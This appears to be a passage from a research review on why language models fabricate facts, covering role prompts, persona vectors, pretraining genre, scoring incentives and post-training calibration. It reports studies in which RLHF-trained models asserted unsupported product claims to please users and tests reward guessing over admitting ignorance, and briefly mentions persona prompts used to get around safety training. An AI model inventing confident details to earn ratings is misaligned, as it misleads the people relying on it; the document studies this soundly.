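### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

A role can't give a model new facts, but it may affect whether the model uses the ones it has. To test this, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, first checked which factual questions three small models could answer reliably. They asked each one six times, after three worked examples, and counted the answer as known if the model was right every time. The models met this standard for about two thirds of the questions in TriviaQA and about a third of those in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

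They then asked the known questions again with a different introduction and only one worked example. The table shows how often the models now got them wrong, averaged over Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

| Type of introduction | What it is like | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | an ordinary request for help, or a carefully written instruction | 4.6% | 8.9% |
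| Truthful | "Deliver answers that are both truthful and exact." | 4.7% | 9.9% |
| Persona | a request in the voice of, for example, a nervous grandmother or a bartender | 4.9% | 11.4% |
| Alice and Bob | a story about two students who only need to pass a test | 5.6% | 11.7% |

The rates for individual models ranged from 3.7% to 6.4% on TriviaQA and from 7.1% to 13.9% on Natural Questions. Telling a model to be truthful and accurate didn't prevent these errors. With that instruction, Llama changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

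The personas in this experiment are different ways for the user to talk, so the results don't show what happens when a model plays an expert. In one, the user says the questions are "so important to me", which is a stakes cue, but the published rates combine that persona with nine others. The story about Alice and Bob had the highest average rates on both sets. Its statement that guessing is better than leaving an answer blank could be responsible, but so could its deliberate spelling mistakes or its statement that a score of 50% is enough.

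The differences between the introductions are small compared with the errors that all of them produced. Some of those errors may come from using one worked example instead of three, as all four types did. For any one model, two types of introduction shared only 29% to 47% of their errors. Each introduction seems to disrupt recall of a somewhat different set of facts, which looks more like general sensitivity to wording than a response to what the introduction says.

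To check whether the models still held the facts, Simhi and colleagues shifted the models' internal activity during answering away from the pattern typical of wrong answers and toward the pattern typical of right ones. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, compared with 5% to 7% on questions that the models had never answered correctly. The shift adds no information, so the larger gain on known questions supports the idea that the models still held some of the answers, although most of the errors remained.

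Most of these errors are also ordinary mistakes, not fabrications; the Arctic fox, for example, is a real animal. The scoring counted any reply that didn't match the expected answer as an error, so it could have included replies such as "I don't know". The experiment shows that a model can produce a fact with one prompt and not with another, but it doesn't show what the model invents when it can't.

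### Finding a trait inside a model

Researchers can also look for a tendency to make things up in the model's internal activity, without waiting for false answers. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that tested reference lists, introduced one way of doing this in *Persona Vectors*. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, used a version of the method on a small Llama model:

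1. They had another model write five pairs of opposing instructions for each trait. For empathy, one instruction asks for deep understanding and the other for detachment.
2. They gave Llama 40 questions with every instruction, which produced 400 answers per trait.
3. A judge model rated how strongly each answer showed the trait, and they discarded the answers that didn't follow their instruction.
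4. They recorded Llama's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers for each piece of text, and averaged it over each group of answers.
5. They subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, called a persona vector.

In a model with only two internal numbers, the average might be (6, 2) for answers full of inventions and (2, 2) for truthful ones. The persona vector is then (4, 0), which means that only the first number is related to inventing things. To measure a new prompt, a researcher calculates how far its activity lies along that direction:

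score = (a · v) / |v|

Here a is the activity, v is the persona vector and |v| is its length. A prompt with the activity (5, 7) scores 20/4 = 5. To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of v to its activity while it writes. Adding half of v turns (5, 7) into (7, 7). Kumaran and colleagues used a similar subtraction to make Gemma more or less willing to abstain.

Chen's group found such a direction for hallucination. Adding it to a model's activity made the model invent more, although very strong steering also damaged its general abilities. This shows that a change inside the model can make it invent more even when the question stays the same. A role or a formal setting could in principle have the same effect.

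Researchers find the direction by instructing the model to make things up, and a model that invents on request may be doing something different from one that supplies a false citation in a brief. The direction might partly represent the model following an odd instruction, or the style of a tall tale.

Karny and colleagues found directions for both formality and hallucination, so their study is one of the few that could connect the two. To test each direction, they had a model write 25 instructions asking for the trait at five levels, and checked whether the scores rose with the level. The level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for the traits with a strong fit, which included formality, but only 34% for hallucination. They suggest that hallucination is harder to produce on demand than formality, and that refusals may have left them with fewer usable answers. The test also compares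 the scores only with what the instructions asked for, not with how much the model made up.

They don't report how the two directions relate. The comparison would be a short calculation:

similarity = (f · h) / (|f| |h|)

Here f is the formality direction and h is the hallucination direction. A value near 0 would mean that making the model more formal doesn't move it toward or away from hallucination. A clearly positive value would mean that formality moves the model toward hallucination, and a negative value would mean that formality moves it away. In addition, 80 people wrote instructions for a chatbot that gives emotional support, and each set of instructions was scored for both traits. Those scores could show whether more formal instructions tended to score higher on hallucination.

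Even a positive similarity would need a follow-up test, because the formal answers may have been longer or more detailed, and the formality direction would then include those features too. It would be more convincing to steer a model toward formality, ask it for the same number of facts and count the false ones.

### How far an expert role moves a model

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a related method to compare whole characters. They asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, including a lawyer, a ghost and a swarm, and collected up to 1,200 answers for each role. They averaged each model's activity for each role and for its normal behavior as an assistant. They then subtracted the average of all the roles from the assistant average to get a direction, the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis shows how close it is to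 its usual character.

Professional roles such as consultant, reviewer, analyst, lawyer and researcher are near the assistant's end of the axis, while bards and ghosts are far from it. When told to play one of the 50 closest roles, the models usually took on the job but still described themselves as AI. For example, one model with a legal role introduced itself as a language model that can give legal advice. An expert role therefore seems to change a model's usual character only slightly, which fits the nearly flat accuracy scores in the study by Xiao and colleagues.

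When Lu and colleagues pushed the models' activity away from the assistant, the models did start to invent things. Qwen, in the role of an economist, said it was born in São Paulo. In the role of a debugger, it claimed to be Alex Carter, with more than ten years of experience. Lu and colleagues counted how often such human identities appeared. But they had asked questions such as "Who are you?", so the inventions are about the model itself. The results don't show whether the economist would also make up statistics, or a lawyer would make up cases.

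The expert role was the same before and after the push, so the role alone wasn't enough to produce a false biography. The models first had to lose some of their usual character. Post-training creates part of that character, but Lu and colleagues found a similar axis in a base model. This fits the view that base models learn to imitate different kinds of writers.

Staying close to the assistant doesn't prevent fabrication, since models that nobody has steered or given a role still invent references and court cases. Lu and colleagues also tried limiting how far the model's activity could drift from the assistant. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used a persona to get around safety training, and hardly affected scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics. They didn't test whether it reduced invented facts.

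Ordinary conversations can also move a model along the axis. Practical instructions, technical questions and requests for editing kept models close to the assistant. Emotional disclosures, questions about the model's own nature and requests to write in a particular author's voice moved them away. A request for a formal memo is more like the first group. If moving away from the assistant makes a model invent more facts, asking it to write like a particular novelist would be riskier than asking it to write like a lawyer.

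## Does the habit come from the text models learn from?

Models invent references and court cases even in their usual character as assistants, so the cause may lie earlier, in pretraining, when a model learns to continue documents written by people. Whoever wrote a brief, paper or hospital note had usually looked up the details first.

### Formal documents leave few gaps

A lawyer who can't remember a citation finds it before filing the brief or drops the point, so finished briefs almost never mention that the author forgot which case it was. A model trained on both briefs and chats learns that a volume and page number follow a case name in a brief but seldom in a chat. It doesn't learn to look anything up, because the finished brief doesn't show the search.

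Sentences in which people admit ignorance are little help, because what the writer didn't know has nothing to do with what the model doesn't know.

Some made-up numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose a base model reaches a point in a text where a citation could go, and its best candidate has a 5% chance of being right. Casual text omits the citation 70% of the time, and a brief omits it 2% of the time. If the model follows these habits, it will produce:

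| | Casual message | Legal brief |
|---|---|---|
| No citation | 70% | 2% |
| A correct citation | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| A false citation | 28.5% | 93.1% |
| False share of the citations given | 95% | 95% |

The model has the same knowledge in both cases, but the brief contains a false citation more than three times as often. The last row is the same for both. The brief has more false citations because it has more citations overall, which fits the weak form of the prediction that a serious setting leads models to supply more than their knowledge supports.

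In the strong form, a larger share of the details would be false, which can happen if casual writers mostly mention things that are well known. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that half of the cases are famous and the model is right about them 95% of the time, while half are obscure and it is right about them 5% of the time. If the model follows casual writers in citing 80% of the famous cases and 10% of the obscure ones, 15% of its casual citations will be false. If it follows briefs in citing 98% of both, half of its citations in briefs will be false, because it will give details about obscure cases that people chatting would have left vague.

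The premise about formal text is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) points out that pretraining data often consists only of written text from the internet, and suggests that podcasts, news transcripts and conversations could teach models more ways to express uncertainty. It does not count how often each kind of text admits ignorance.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* treats hedges as a feature of formal prose, especially academic prose. An author can write that a result "may suggest" something and still give the exact year and page of every source. The genre explanation therefore works best for details that an author can look up, such as names, dates and citations.

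In the same study, models hedged most when the prompt named no setting. They hedged less in the news and school settings, as the genre explanation would predict, but also in the informal Reddit setting.

### Learning the form before the facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of learning in small models. They generated biographies of fictional people, each with a unique name, birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and home city. A typical sentence was "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai." They tested each person's details in sentence patterns that the model hadn't seen for that person, so it couldn't succeed by repeating a memorized sentence.

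The models first learned which details were possible and how common each one was. They could then predict that a city follows "is a native of", but not which city for a given person. They attended more to the words that indicated the type of detail than to the person's name. They began to learn facts about individuals only after their performance had stayed flat for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

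Zucchet and colleagues also tested the models on people who weren't in the training data. At first, a model spread its predictions about these people over all the possible cities. As soon as it began to learn facts about people in the training data, it also began to predict wrong details about the others with too much confidence. A lack of knowledge alone therefore doesn't explain the confident errors, because they appeared as the model was learning.

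The models were less confident about strangers than about people they had seen in training. But every training biography contained all six details, and none said that a birthplace was unknown, so the models had no chance to learn to leave a detail out. The experiment supports the idea that form comes before fact, but it used only one kind of document, so it can't show whether a more casual kind would have led to fewer invented details.

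### Why judging is easier than writing

Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would lead to errors even if every document in the training data were true. Their proof compares writing with the easier task of judging whether a given piece of text is valid. Half of the examples to be judged are valid, and half are errors picked at random.

Any language model can take this test. It accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues show that

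writing error rate ≥ 2 × judging error rate − V/E − δ.

V is the number of valid responses. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between how often the model's output falls above the threshold and how often real text does. The factor of 2 comes from the judging test, in which half the examples are valid texts and half are errors.

Suppose a model has to give the birthday of someone who does not appear in its training text. There is one right date and there are 364 wrong ones, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so as a judge it rejects every date. It is wrong only about the true dates, which gives a judging error rate of 50%. The formula then gives a minimum writing error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0, or 99.7%. When the model writes a date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

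### Facts that appear once

The second result concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. It depends on the singleton rate, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. Suppose there are ten examples, with one person's birthday appearing six times, another's twice and two other people's once each. The singleton rate is then 20%. A calibrated base model with that rate and a large training set should get at least about 20% of such questions wrong.

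The reasoning uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of the world a sample has missed. If a fifth of the examples concern people who appear only once, then about a fifth of new questions will probably concern people who don't appear at all. The model can only guess those people's birthdays, so its errors may concern them rather than the people who appear once. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because those facts appear many times.

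The full formula is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. It holds with a probability of at least 99%. For birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is 7.7% with a million examples and 18.0% with 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method can get the error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, so with enough data the floor is close to the best that such a model can do.

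These results rest on several assumptions:

- The training data contains no errors. With errors in the data, models might do worse.
- The model is well calibrated, as pretraining tends to make it. Kalai and colleagues reprint a test in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning.
- The facts are random, and the answer to one question gives no clue to another.
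- There is only one way to write each fact.
- The questions in the training data come from the same mix as the ones that users ask later.

"I don't know" counts as a valid answer, so adding such answers to the training data doesn't by itself remove the errors. But a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, though it would not be as well calibrated as the proof requires. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, and say that later training should ideally remove those that pretraining creates.

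The theorem doesn't cover register, but register could affect the probability, set separately for each question, that the training data gives an answer instead of "I don't know". In the made-up example above, that probability would be 30% for casual text and 98% for a brief. But the theorem also assumes that each question's correct answer is chosen independently, so it can't represent a single fact that people ask about in two different styles. The theorem explains why a base model has gaps in its knowledge that it might fill by guessing, but predicting that it guesses more often in a brief also requires the genre explanation.

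### Does frequency explain invented references?

The singleton account doesn't easily explain invented references. As Kalai and colleagues note, a published work usually appears in several places, such as its author's website, a publication server and other papers' reference lists. Few references should therefore be singletons, yet models often invent them. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The singleton rate sets only a minimum error rate, so a higher rate is consistent with the theorem, but something else must cause many of these errors.

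Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, tested whether GPT-4.1 gives more accurate references for papers it has probably seen more often, using citation counts as a proxy for how often it saw them. The model recommended five papers on each of 20 computer-science topics. Niimi looked up all 100 on Google Scholar and gave each reference 2 points if it was fully correct, 1 if some details were wrong and 0 if the paper didn't exist. References with more citations than the median of 818 averaged 1.245 points, and the others averaged 0.725.

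That comparison is partly circular. Nineteen of the papers didn't exist. Nonexistent papers normally have no citations, so all nineteen probably fell into the low group with a score of 0. If they did, the real papers in that group averaged about 1.16, not far below the high group.

A second analysis leaves out the invented papers. Among the other 81, the more citations a paper had, the closer GPT-4.1's version came to the real reference, with a correlation of 0.75 on a logarithmic scale of citations. Above about 1,000 citations, the model reproduced references almost word for word. This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 recalls famous papers more accurately, at least in one field. Dahl and colleagues similarly found that models hallucinated less about prominent Supreme Court cases. But because the citation analysis covers only papers that exist, it doesn't show how frequency affects the invention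 of entire papers.

Niimi's prompt is also relevant to the genre explanation. Niimi told the model to leave a field empty if unsure, so a partial reference was acceptable. But Niimi thinks that asking for a fixed set of labeled fields, with no explanations, effectively prevented the model from saying that it didn't know. One invented reference, to a paper called "Self-Attention for Raw Numerical Tabular Data", has no volume or page numbers. The model may have left those fields blank while making up the title and author names. If a model leaves only minor details blank, permission to do so may do little to prevent invented references.

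### Inventions as guesses

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* that models' made-up answers are guesses. Students guess on multiple-choice tests, but most wouldn't answer every history question with "John Smith", even though the name has a tiny chance of being right. Even fewer would write an essay saying that Thomas Edison invented the cotton gin in 1910 and cite the "historian John Smith". For most students, the small chance of a better grade isn't worth the embarrassment.

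During pretraining, a model guesses the next piece of text trillions of times. Alexander argues that it gains from even a very unlikely guess and has no embarrassment to hold it back. That could explain why demands for detail are riskier for models than for people. A person who doesn't know the answer finds bluffing more awkward as the details add up, but a model may keep guessing.

Alexander's claim that wrong guesses go unpunished isn't accurate for pretraining. A reader replied in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that a model gives a probability to every possible next word instead of choosing one, and the penalty depends on how little it gave to the word that came next. The penalty is usually minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so a model that gave the right word a 50% chance has a penalty of 0.69, and one that gave it 1% has a penalty of 4.6. Putting too much probability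 on a wrong word raises the penalty because it leaves less for the right one. Alexander's description better fits exam-style grading later in development.

The guessing view still holds after this correction, because the model's uncertainty is in its probabilities, which the reader doesn't see. To write a document, the model has to pick one name. A name with a 5% chance looks the same on the page as one with a 99% chance, and briefs have no customary way to show the difference.

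Alexander first planned to call the outputs lies, because researchers have seen activity associated with deception inside models while they hallucinate. He dropped the word because the model has no better answer than "John Smith" to hide. His reasoning seems right for facts the model never learned. It fits less well when a model gets a question wrong with one wording and right with another, because that model did have a better answer.

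Models can guess like this without a formal document. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to give the day and month of Adam Kalai's birthday "if you know". In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although the real date is in autumn. In their later paper, they asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for and got three different wrong answers, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Neither question is formal or mentions stakes, but both ask for something specific.

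### What kind of writer would know this?

A model that continues text in the right style may also be inferring things about the writer. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that models can infer characteristics of a text's likely writer, such as their beliefs and goals, and that this affects what the models write next.

On this view, if the opening of a document suggests a knowledgeable author, the model should favor what such an author would write over a popular myth. That could make it more accurate about facts it has learned. When it hasn't learned the facts, it can still imitate the author's exactness without having done the author's research. A formal style might therefore make a model more accurate about famous cases and lead it to invent more about obscure ones.

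Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, came close to testing whether telling a model the source of a text makes it more accurate. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on documents that began with the address of their source website. For the last 10% of training, they left the addresses out so that the model would also work without them. They then asked it the same multiple-choice questions with different addresses in front of them.

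| Test | No address | 4chan | Fact Monster |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 54.7% | 53.6% | 60.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 48.4% | 47.8% | 52.4% |
| ARC Easy | 69.6% | 66.7% | 70.7% |
| ARC Challenge | 43.2% | 41.1% | 45.7% |

4chan is an anonymous message board known for offensive posts, and Fact Monster is a trivia website. The Fact Monster address raised scores on all four tests, by up to 6.2 points. The model evidently contained the information to answer some questions that it got wrong without the address, as the writer-imitation view predicts.

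This doesn't show that formality helps, because a trivia site isn't a formal source. Its pages may also resemble the test questions more closely than a message board's do. The effect nearly disappeared in a model with ordinary pretraining. When Gao and colleagues put a suitable invented address before each of ten tests, that model's average score went from 55.7% to 55.8%. A Wikipedia address did make its free writing less toxic, so the model had learned something about how sources differ in tone. The test questions were multiple choice, so the experiment can't show whether a respectable source leads a model to invent more when it doesn't know the answer.

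Models may also pick up associations that have little to do with careful writing. Zhou (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, added 50 expressions of certainty, doubt or evidence to questions for earlier models. Expressions of high certainty, such as "I'm sure it's", lowered accuracy by 7% compared with expressions of low certainty, while phrases that name a source, such as "Wikipedia says it's", improved it. A search of a popular pretraining dataset suggests this may be because, on question-and-answer websites, expressions of uncertainty were more common in answers and expressions of certainty in questions. A model might therefore associate a confident tone with people asking for help. If models learn associations like that, nobody can predict how they will react to a formal style just from how careful formal authors are.

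### Sorting the training data by register

In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) sorted English web pages into registers such as news, opinion, how-to instructions, discussion forums and informational descriptions, and trained a separate model with 1.71 billion parameters on each. They then gave every model the same nine multiple-choice tests.

More formal training text did not consistently give better scores. Training on informational descriptions, which include wikis, gave the best scores on MMLU, which covers academic subjects, and on both ARC tests, which cover school science. But the model trained only on news was among the worst overall, while the one trained on opinion pieces, including reviews and sermons, ranked fourth in the main comparison of single registers. Instructional text helped with physical reasoning but barely helped with general knowledge.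 The best models were trained on a mixture of registers.

Changing the register of the training data also changes the facts in it, so a model trained on wikis may do better on science because wikis contain more science. The study's categories also don't separate out legal briefs or hospital notes. The study shows that register affects what a model learns, as the genre explanation requires, but it doesn't measure what a model does when it has learned how a kind of text is written but not the relevant facts.

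The format of a request can by itself change a finished assistant's answer. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) compares answers in ordinary chat with answers in JSON, a rigid format of labeled fields that software can read. In JSON, 31 of the 44 models gave more generic answers, closer to what other models gave. Some also developed habitual answers that they didn't have in chat. If the same happens with facts a model doesn't know, a form with blank fields might lead it to give the most common name, like Alexander's "John Smith". But the comparison doesn't test whether the answers are true.

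None of these experiments compares how often a base model invents the same missing fact in a casual message and in a brief, so the genre explanation is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it directly by stopping the text just before a citation and calculating the probability that a base model gives to a particular case, to a vague phrase such as "an earlier decision", and to an admission of ignorance. They could repeat this for real cases that the model has and hasn't learned, and compare the results with how often human authors leave the detail out. That would replace the made-up 70% and 2% with measured figures, and show whether the model follows the genre's habits even when it hasn't learned the citation.

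## Does the habit come from training on ratings and test scores?

Post-training could remove a base model's habit of guessing if developers rewarded the model for saying it doesn't know. But the usual rewards often favor guessing. People may give higher ratings to answers that look complete and confident, and most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

### What a 10% guess earns

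Suppose a test includes 100 questions on which a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right. Right-or-wrong grading gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a false answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses would score about 10 and give about 90 false answers, while one that always says "I don't know" would score zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers.

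Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many false answers.

The researchers then told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers earned credit and that it should guess if unsure. The share of questions it declined fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its share of right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right. The extra right answers still put it ahead of o4-mini on accuracy.

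Kalai and colleagues also found that nine of the ten influential tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. An "I don't know" could therefore score below an answer with invented details.

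Test scores can affect models even when developers don't train on the tests, because developers use the scores to choose training data, methods and which version to release. For example, Kalai and colleagues tested a check for disagreement between two answers. It reduced errors in four frontier models but also lowered their accuracy, in Grok 4's case from 49% to 36%. A team that cared mainly about accuracy would reject this safeguard. In its summary of Kalai and colleagues' work, OpenAI says that tests don't directly cause hallucinations but encourage guessing. The argument for this incentive is convincing, but it doesn't measure how much of today's guessing the incentive causes.

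Kalai and colleagues propose adding a stated confidence target and error penalty to the tests that developers already care about, such as SWE-bench, which uses real software problems. They doubt that more specialized hallucination tests would help, since a good score there can't make up for a worse one on the main leaderboards. Some exams for people, including India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT, have also had an announced penalty for wrong answers. But Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users rarely state a confidence target.

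The grading argument alone doesn't predict that models will make up more in serious settings. In the first version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues write that models are "always in 'test-taking' mode", which would make them guess as readily about a pop song as about a court case. For models to make up more in formal or professional work, something else would have to strengthen the pressure to guess there.

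### Ratings from people who can't check

Perhaps the people who rate serious answers expect thoroughness but can't check the details. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the models that predict their ratings in RLHF learn this preference.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested a model trained to please users who couldn't check its claims. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. In a simulated shop, the assistant had a table of product features, and the user saw only the prices. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios. The table listed the cheapest product as having the feature the user wanted, listed it as lacking the feature, or left the entry blank.

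The table below shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

| Entry in the assistant's table | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Blank | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

A positive claim about a blank entry is a fabrication, since nothing in the material supports it. When an entry was blank, the model said that the feature was unknown in 62.3% of cases before RLHF and 9.7% afterwards. Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model believed from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. After RLHF, it asserted claims much more often even when it considered them unlikely, so the training seems to have changed what the model claimed more than what it believed.

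This is strong evidence that rewarding satisfaction can lead models to make things up, but the models were small and the reward was unusually crude. The effect appeared in an ordinary shop setting, so it doesn't depend on formal language or high stakes.

Some made-up numbers show how the same mechanism could be worse in serious settings. Suppose a rater gives 1 point for each detail that looks right, takes off 4 points for each one they catch as false, and gives nothing for a blank. The model has a detail with a 10% chance of being right. If the rater catches a fraction q of false details, the average reward for including it is

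0.1 + 0.9 × [(1 − q) − 4q] = 1 − 4.5q.

A guess lowers the score by an average of 1.25 points when the rater knows the subject and catches half of the false details, but raises it by about 0.78 points when the rater catches 5%. Guessing raises the average score whenever the rater catches fewer than about 22% of false details.

If raters can recognize a wrong film title but not a wrong page number in a law report, training will punish inventions in a chat about films but reward them in a legal brief. But if a developer hires lawyers to rate legal answers, or has raters look up every citation, the brief might be checked more strictly. Which answers are checked more strictly depends on who rates them and how much time the raters have. Automated graders don't necessarily solve the problem. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even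 in mathematics.

The example answers that models imitate in post-training could have a similar effect. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) discusses earlier findings that models learn new facts slowly from such examples and may hallucinate more once they have learned them. Expert answers about medicine or law may contain more facts that the model didn't learn in pretraining. If so, imitating them could teach the model to make up details when it doesn't know them, especially in those subjects.

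### Caution about medicine and law

Safety training might have the opposite effect by teaching models to be careful with medical and legal questions. Some models become more reluctant in serious settings. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, tended to refuse when Luo and colleagues asked it to put a doubtful document into an official text.

But a model can be cautious about harm without recognizing that a fact is missing. For example, it can recommend seeing a doctor and still make up the dose. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, for reasons such as a false premise or missing information. One question is how much of a drug to give a dog, given the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The researchers counted a response as abstention if it pointed out the problem or expressed uncertainty, even if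 it gave a partial answer.

On MediQ, the medical set, models almost never abstained when they should have, but they did nearly perfectly on a general set of questions with unknown answers. Whatever caution these models had learned about medicine didn't reliably make them notice missing information. The two sets differ in more than their subject, though, so the gap doesn't show that medicine makes models less careful. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

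### More confident errors after post-training

Comparing a model before and after post-training gives more direct evidence. GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning than before it in one test, which Kalai and colleagues reprint from OpenAI's 2023 report.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made the comparison for five more recent pairs of base and post-trained models, using 22,267 factual questions with no answer options. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave each piece of its answer, and counted errors made with at least 95% confidence.

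| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Correct, base | Correct, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 52.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 45.9% | 37.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 55.3% | 45.6% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 57.7% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 51.0% | 43.4% |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common. The base models also failed to answer 42% to 54% of the questions correctly, but they were rarely sure of their wrong answers. The fall in correct answers is harder to interpret, because the scoring checked only for the right name and would have counted "I don't know" as wrong.

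Huang and colleagues asked for ten more answers to each question that had produced a confident error, and the post-trained models repeated the same false name in 68.4% of cases. Asking a model again is therefore a weaker check for these errors than for invented references, which usually changed from one run to the next.

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the models rather than to the chat format people normally use. In a separate comparison of three models, the post-trained versions still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base versions when both were given the same bare text to complete. Judging by the counts, though, the format seems to matter more than that. Llama 3 8B made 18 confident errors as a base model, 637 after post-training in the chat format, and 108 after post-training with the bare text. Only about 15% of the increase remained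 without the chat format, compared with 34% for Qwen3 8B and 51% for Mistral 7B. A request's layout can evidently make a post-trained model much more confident about the same wrong answers, so a formal document might do so too, although this experiment didn't include one.

### Which stage of post-training matters

Post-training usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference training, it learns to favor the better of two answers. Many models then go through reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as math problems. Researchers can see what each stage changes in Tulu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1, because copies saved after each stage are public.

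Huang and colleagues found that confident errors grew across Tulu 3's training stages. Moon found a similar pattern in Tulu 3 and three other open model families. Between supervised fine-tuning and preference training, the gap between confidence and accuracy on multiple-choice questions grew by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed.

AbstentionBench reports more favorable results for the early stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly made Tulu 3 better at abstaining on questions with no definite answer. The main exception was questions with missing details, which Tulu 3 abstained on much less often after supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data may have had too few such questions. The final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, made the model worse at abstaining.

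These results are compatible. A model can learn to answer "nobody knows" when a question is clearly unanswerable and also become more confident in its wrong answers to ordinary questions. The second change matters more for the imaginary memo to the appointments committee, because the memo's questions have answers that the model hasn't learned.

Training for step-by-step reasoning seems to make models abstain less often. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the versions they were built from and found that abstention fell by an average of 24%. When they removed necessary information from math problems, the reasoning models often made up the missing facts. The models sometimes expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. More time to reason generally raised accuracy on solvable problems and either lowered abstention on unsolvable ones or left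 it unchanged, though OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. We would expect this from the grading argument, since a model that earns points only for correct solutions gains nothing by saying that a problem can't be solved.

Not every kind of post-training damages calibration. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3 4B on the same data with different methods. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.034 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.135 after reinforcement learning. The model had been through reinforcement learning before the experiment, so supervised fine-tuning repaired much of its overconfidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) adds that the effect of each method depends on when researchers measure confidence during reasoning.

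### Facts that post-trained models can't recall

Post-training may also increase errors by making facts harder to recall. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) asked models for facts such as the area of a lake, the capacity of a stadium or the city where someone died. They gave the base version of Gemma 3 27B a few completed sentences, such as "The total area of Lake Victoria is 68800 square kilometres", and let it finish the next one. The base version scored 0.684 out of 1 on the full task, while the post-trained version scored 0.568 in its chat format.

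The prompt alone doesn't explain the gap. In a smaller test of 100 areas, the base version got 88% right and the post-trained version 58% when both completed the same sentences. Khalil and Mourad conclude that the post-trained model lost facts, partly because its repeated answers included the right area at least once for only 69% of the questions, compared with 95% for the base version. But a more confident model also gives less varied answers, which leaves fewer chances to produce the right one, so the post-trained model may still have the facts. The drop also varied widely, from 35 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B to 8 for Gemma 2 27B.

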